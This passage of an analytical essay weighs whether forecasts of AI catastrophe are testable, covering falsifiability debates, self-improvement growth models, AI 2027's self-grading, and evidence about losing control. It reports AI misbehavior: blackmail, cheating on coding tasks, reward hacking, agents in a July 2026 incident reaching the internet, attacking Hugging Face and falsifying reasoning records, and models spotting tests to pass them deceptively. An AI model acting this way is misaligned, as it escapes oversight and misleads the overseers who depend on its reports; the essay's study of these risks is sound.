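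If that history is right, it is a clear case of adjusting a warning to fit events. But Barnett and colleagues weaken this charge by also arguing that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". The lack of plots counts against the theory only if it predicts such plots in present systems, in which case the theory is testable. They could answer that the theory once predicted plots and its defenders withdrew the prediction, but then they would need to show who made it.

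There is also good reason to doubt that the theory predicts plots yet. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points out that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of people having caught a serious plot by now is 5% if Yudkowsky and Soares are right and 1% if they are wrong. The fact that people haven't caught one then favors their critics by only 1.04 to 1.

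Yudkowsky and Soares cite the behavior of current AIs in an online appendix. Their six examples include a model that resorted to blackmail, a model that cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They think these examples fit the view that AIs have "alien drives" much better than the view that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are human failings, noting for example that Hitler was a person. S.K. replies that almost no person told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims would start playing Hitler. The examples are probably weak evidence about whether AIs' drives are alien or human. They are better evidence against the view that making AIs nice is easy, although Barnett and colleagues note that such behavior is rare.

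A reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Tristan Katz called the question of alien drives a red herring, because a superintelligence with ordinary selfish goals could be just as dangerous. Yarrow Bouchard replied that this is a different argument from the one in the book. Both points seem right, so even a perfect test for alien motives wouldn't settle whether AI is safe.

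Another commenter, nonn, argued that the case for danger has to rest on logic, because some of the worrying behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, and people dismiss experiments that produce it earlier as toys. David Manheim also objected to accepting only empirical evidence. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but several premises here are about how training works, and experiments can check those.

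One such premise is that training gives people little control over what an AI ends up wanting, just as evolution didn't make humans want only to have children. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could shape only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in the network. nonn counters that this control is cruder than it sounds, because people choose only a simple measure of error and a rule for reducing it, and both would easily fit into DNA. Researchers could make progress on this question by training models toward a chosen behavior and counting how often it persists in situations the training never covered.

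A later forum post, *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, is optimistic about AI and agrees that the arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable, but adds that "this does not mean they're wrong". If the arguments can't be falsified, people's estimates depend mostly on what they believed beforehand.

### Is falsifiability symmetric?

Barnett had made a similar complaint on LessWrong in 2024. By his account, several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development, while he put it below 20%. He thought anyone so confident should be able to predict something unusual that would happen before extinction.

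Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If MIRI's theory and a more hopeful one predict the same events until it is too late, they cannot be tested against each other. He considered this unfortunate for everyone but not a reason to prefer the hopeful theory.

Martin Randall disagreed, using the example of the claim that Jesus will come again. If he comes tomorrow, that refutes the claim that he never will, but if he doesn't, neither claim is refuted. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is slight evidence against the claim that he will. Randall then pointed out that they were using different definitions of "falsifiable". He and Barnett called a theory falsifiable if an observation could logically contradict it, whereas Kokotajlo was asking whether any observation would favor one theory over the other.

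Kokotajlo's definition is more useful for forecasts, which usually state probabilities. He is right about the symmetry by that definition. If two theories give every possible observation the same probability, all the likelihood ratios are 1, whichever theory one starts from. Randall's example is hard to refute mainly because it has no date.

If no observation so far could separate the two theories, neither side should have changed its confidence, whether it started at 80% or 20%. Another commenter noted that people at MIRI seemed to have grown more confident over the years. If evidence caused this, they should be able to say what they saw and what they would have expected to see if they were wrong. Someone replied that they might be like mathematicians, who learn new things without new observations. That is possible, but mathematicians can publish their proofs for others to check.

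Yudkowsky's own defense is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, which is sometimes true. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. However, physicists know the half-life because they have measured many atoms of the same kind, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. A closer comparison is a prediction that an asteroid will hit Earth, but an astronomer who makes that prediction can also say where the asteroid should appear in the sky next week.

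### What each side predicted, and what happened in 2026

Bouchard recalled that at least one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought MIRI or Yudkowsky had already correctly predicted how systems such as language models would misbehave. Bouchard disagreed, because researchers knew about one such failure, reward hacking, before MIRI existed. In reward hacking, an AI earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A 1998 paper described a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for riding toward a target but lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles. A correct prediction of reward hacking therefore favors MIRI over people who expected none, but not over most experts in the field.

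In an exchange with Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, a critic complained that attempts to arrange bets on AI doom mostly go nowhere. The critic mentioned one partial exception, a bet between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano about the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is the clearest head-to-head forecast. In 2022 Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favors Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, but only on how fast AI improves.

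Barnett and colleagues also predict that AIs will pass through a long intermediate stage in which they can resist control in some situations but not in others, and that people will notice and correct problems during this stage. They expect the most plausible dangers to resemble existing faults such as flattery and reward hacking.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits part of this prediction well. The agents seem to have been trying to understand an automated scorer, which is close to ordinary reward hacking, and they were too weak to do lasting harm. But OpenAI had noticed agents reaching the open internet in late May, in time to correct the problem, and still didn't prevent the July attack. That is evidence against the more optimistic version of the prediction, in which people promptly fix the faults they notice.

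The July incident supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less than it may seem to. Their argument depends on a gap between a period when AI is too weak to kill everyone and a later period when it isn't. Both they and Barnett and colleagues would expect failures like this one before the gap. The two sides disagree about whether fixes developed on weak systems will still work on strong ones, and one incident with a weak system can't show whether they will.

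### When AI research would speed itself up

Forecasts of rapid AI takeover usually combine two claims. The first is that AI progress will pass a threshold and then accelerate by itself, because better AI does better AI research. The second is that this would end human control. Either could be true without the other, since people might keep control of a very fast process or lose control during a slow one.

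The acceleration claim has a standard model, borrowed from the economics of growth. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effort that goes into improving it:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^c

The number b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and c measures how much extra effort helps. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^(−b) × E^c. If AI does all the research, effort rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(c−b). The growth rate therefore rises only if c is larger than b. If c is smaller, it falls, because the growing difficulty of finding improvements outweighs the extra effort.

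The table sets b to 1 and assumes that A takes 12 months to double the first time.

| c | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

With c at 1.2, the equation makes A infinite after about 7.7 years, which only means that something outside the model must stop the growth. Whether c is 0.8 or 1.2 makes a large difference by the tenth doubling, but it lengthens or shortens the second by less than two months. Software quality is hard to measure, so researchers could easily miss a difference that small.

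AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a 1% rise in A raises effort by less than 1%. Call the actual rise e percent. At an unchanged growth rate, 1% more effort supports a level of A that is c/b percent higher. Multiplying the two gives

R = e × c/b

which works like the reproduction number of a cascade. Each improvement leads to R times as much further improvement, and progress accelerates by itself only if R is above 1.

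*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses richer models with several feedback loops, but also finds that acceleration depends on a product of this kind. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. The paper also warns that AI might improve at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving at broader, economically valuable tasks, so rapidly rising scores could overstate AI's general progress.

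Estimates of c/b, which equals R once AI does everything, are very uncertain. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the founders of Mechanize, had earlier estimated it with Anson Ho from the history of software. They found about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which is too low for acceleration, but estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group, used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a rapid explosion and a steady slowdown.

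Computer chips add to the uncertainty. AI researchers need them for experiments, and better software doesn't quickly produce more of them. If c/b is 1.2 but half of that effect comes from chips whose number stays fixed, automating every researcher gives an R of only 0.6. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, used data from four AI companies to estimate how well researchers' work can replace computing power. One version of their analysis suggested that it can replace computing power easily, and another that it hardly can at all. The data were too limited to show which was right.

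Anthropic's safety policy has used a simpler test, whether AI could compress two years of progress at the average pace of 2018–2024 into one year. A sustained doubling of pace would be a large change and is easier to observe than R, but it wouldn't show that progress had begun to accelerate by itself. If staff and chips keep growing steadily, feedback multiplies the long-run pace of progress by 1/(1 − R), so an R of 0.5 is enough to double it permanently. Higher spending could also speed up progress, so the test has to isolate AI's contribution.

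The writer Ramez Naam asked in September 2026 where the "intelligence explosion" was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he read them correctly, they count against a high R today, but they are weaker evidence about the next few years, because R may stay low until AI can handle the last difficult steps. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can get at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Someone who expects a late jump for this reason should say which steps are missing and when AI will manage them, because otherwise flat results could never count against the claim.

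### How AI 2027 has fared

Kokotajlo and four co-authors did more than most forecasters to make claims about rapid AI takeover checkable. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes the following years mostly a few months at a time. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming in early 2027, then its research, and has a superintelligence by about the end of that year. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other its developers slow down and keep control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors didn't present 2027 as certain, and his own median was already 2028.

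In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on a popular programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best models then scored about 75%. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on track. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the automation of programming would move from March 2027 to about March 2028, and superintelligence to about the middle of 2029.

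They deserve credit for grading themselves and reporting a shortfall. But the predictions for 2025 hardly test the acceleration claim, because in the scenario AI barely speeds up research until 2026. Someone who extended the trends of 2024 would have expected many of the same events. The standard run of *The Limits to Growth* had the same problem, since it also resembled its rivals until about the time it predicted a downturn. The comparison becomes more informative from 2026 on, because in the scenario AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and much faster still in 2027.

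A critic who writes as titotal attacked the models behind the dates. In one version, the length of the programming tasks that AI can do keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T, then all of them together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

so the model reaches tasks of infinite length after ten times the first doubling period. The first ten doublings take 6.5T, the first twenty take 8.8T and the first thirty take 9.6T. An AI that started out a thousand times worse would need about ten more doublings, yet starting from twenty this would delay the result by less than one T. A model that is so insensitive to how good AI is today gets its date mostly from the assumed 10%. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and later replaced the model with one that gave later dates.

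The Atlantic forecast had a similar weakness, because its date came largely from assuming a fold. Both forecasts gave enough detail for a critic to find the problem, which would be impossible with a bare statement that superintelligence is near.

### Evidence about losing control

Researchers have much less evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape human control than about the speed of AI progress, which they can measure every month regardless of the AI's goals. An obedient AI and one pretending to be obedient would behave the same way in any test they recognized as a test. S.K. thinks the best current models can probably already detect when people are testing them.

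Barnett and colleagues answer this kind of worry with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that this suspicion is implausible without specific evidence. It is implausible because we know from countless cases that very few coworkers are poisoners, and we have no such base rate for superintelligent AIs.

Tests can still provide some evidence if the AI doesn't always recognize them. Suppose a deceptive AI recognizes 90% of tests and misbehaves in half of the rest. It then fails 5% of tests, so each pass favors honesty by 1.05 to 1, and it takes about 59 independent passes to reach 20 to 1. If evaluators make the tests realistic enough that the AI recognizes only half of them, 11 passes are enough. If it recognizes all of them, no number of passes is enough. Researchers can therefore make progress just by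 measuring how often models recognize tests.

Researchers can also test the people and tools that are supposed to catch a deceptive AI. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. The exercise shows that auditors can sometimes find a planted objective in a model that does little to resist them. Repeating it with stronger models would show whether auditors can still do so as models improve.

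AI 2027 also offers an early sign to look for, which is whether AIs still reason in readable, honest English. In the scenario, as S.K. summarizes it, nobody notices that one generation of AI has become misaligned, because it no longer reasons in words that people can read. AI 2027 concedes that if the AIs that first automate research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story more hopeful. In the July 2026 investigation, readable records of the agents' reasoning helped outsiders work out what the agents had wanted. That somewhat favors the hopeful version, although some agents had falsified parts of their records. If leading companies switched to models whose reasoning nobody can read, that would count against it.

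None of this evidence covers the final step to superintelligence. A method might catch every deceptive model up to some level of ability and fail just above it, possibly without warning. At most, tests can show how detection changes as models improve, and how far anyone has to extrapolate from the strongest model tested to a superintelligence.

Betting doesn't avoid the difficulty either. In the discussion under the essay by Barnett and colleagues, Vasco Grilo offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for AI. Since money is useless to someone who is dead, nonn suggested that the skeptic pay $1,000 now and get back $2,000 in 2035, adjusted for investment returns, if life is still normal. That is a good deal for anyone who puts the chance that money will no longer matter by then above 50%. But Grilo put the chance of not being repaid for ordinary reasons at around 25%, and the chance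 of human extinction this century at much less than 1%, so the odds he asked for would depend more on his trust in a stranger than on his view of AI.

### The skeptics' own forecasts

Some skeptics' forecasts are no easier to test. Barnett and colleagues write that people can make AIs safer through repeated testing and adjustment, and point to how much more controllable language models became between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They don't say how safe future AIs will be, by when, or what would show that the method had failed. They can take an absence of serious incidents as a sign that adjustment is working, and explain any that occur as the visible problems of the intermediate stage, from which developers will learn. Their claim fits both outcomes, which is the same fault they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of.

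Grilo makes a more specific forecast. He puts the chance that a single AI will have more power than all people and other AIs combined within the next ten years at less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The forecast has a deadline and a probability, so it can be scored. But he calls the figure "just a guess", and ten years without such an AI would be only 1.01 times as likely under his figure as under a 1% chance. So much confidence can't come from observation. He supports the figure partly by noting that even Elon Musk's wealth equals only about half a percent of the value of all listed companies. That is reasonable evidence about people, but the dispute is about whether AI will be different.

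Skeptics about acceleration could more easily say in advance what would change their minds. Someone who thinks R will stay below 1 might agree to give up that view if the pace of software progress doubles, and then doubles again, while spending on staff and chips grows no faster than before. A single doubling would not be enough, since an R of 0.5 can produce one.

Barnett and colleagues could make a similar commitment about control. For example, they might predict that through 2028, outside auditors will find at least nine in ten of the hidden motives that researchers plant in the most capable models, and that companies will fix any serious fault within a month of noticing it. The second prediction would already have failed in the case of OpenAI, where about six weeks passed between the company's discovery in late May and the July attack.
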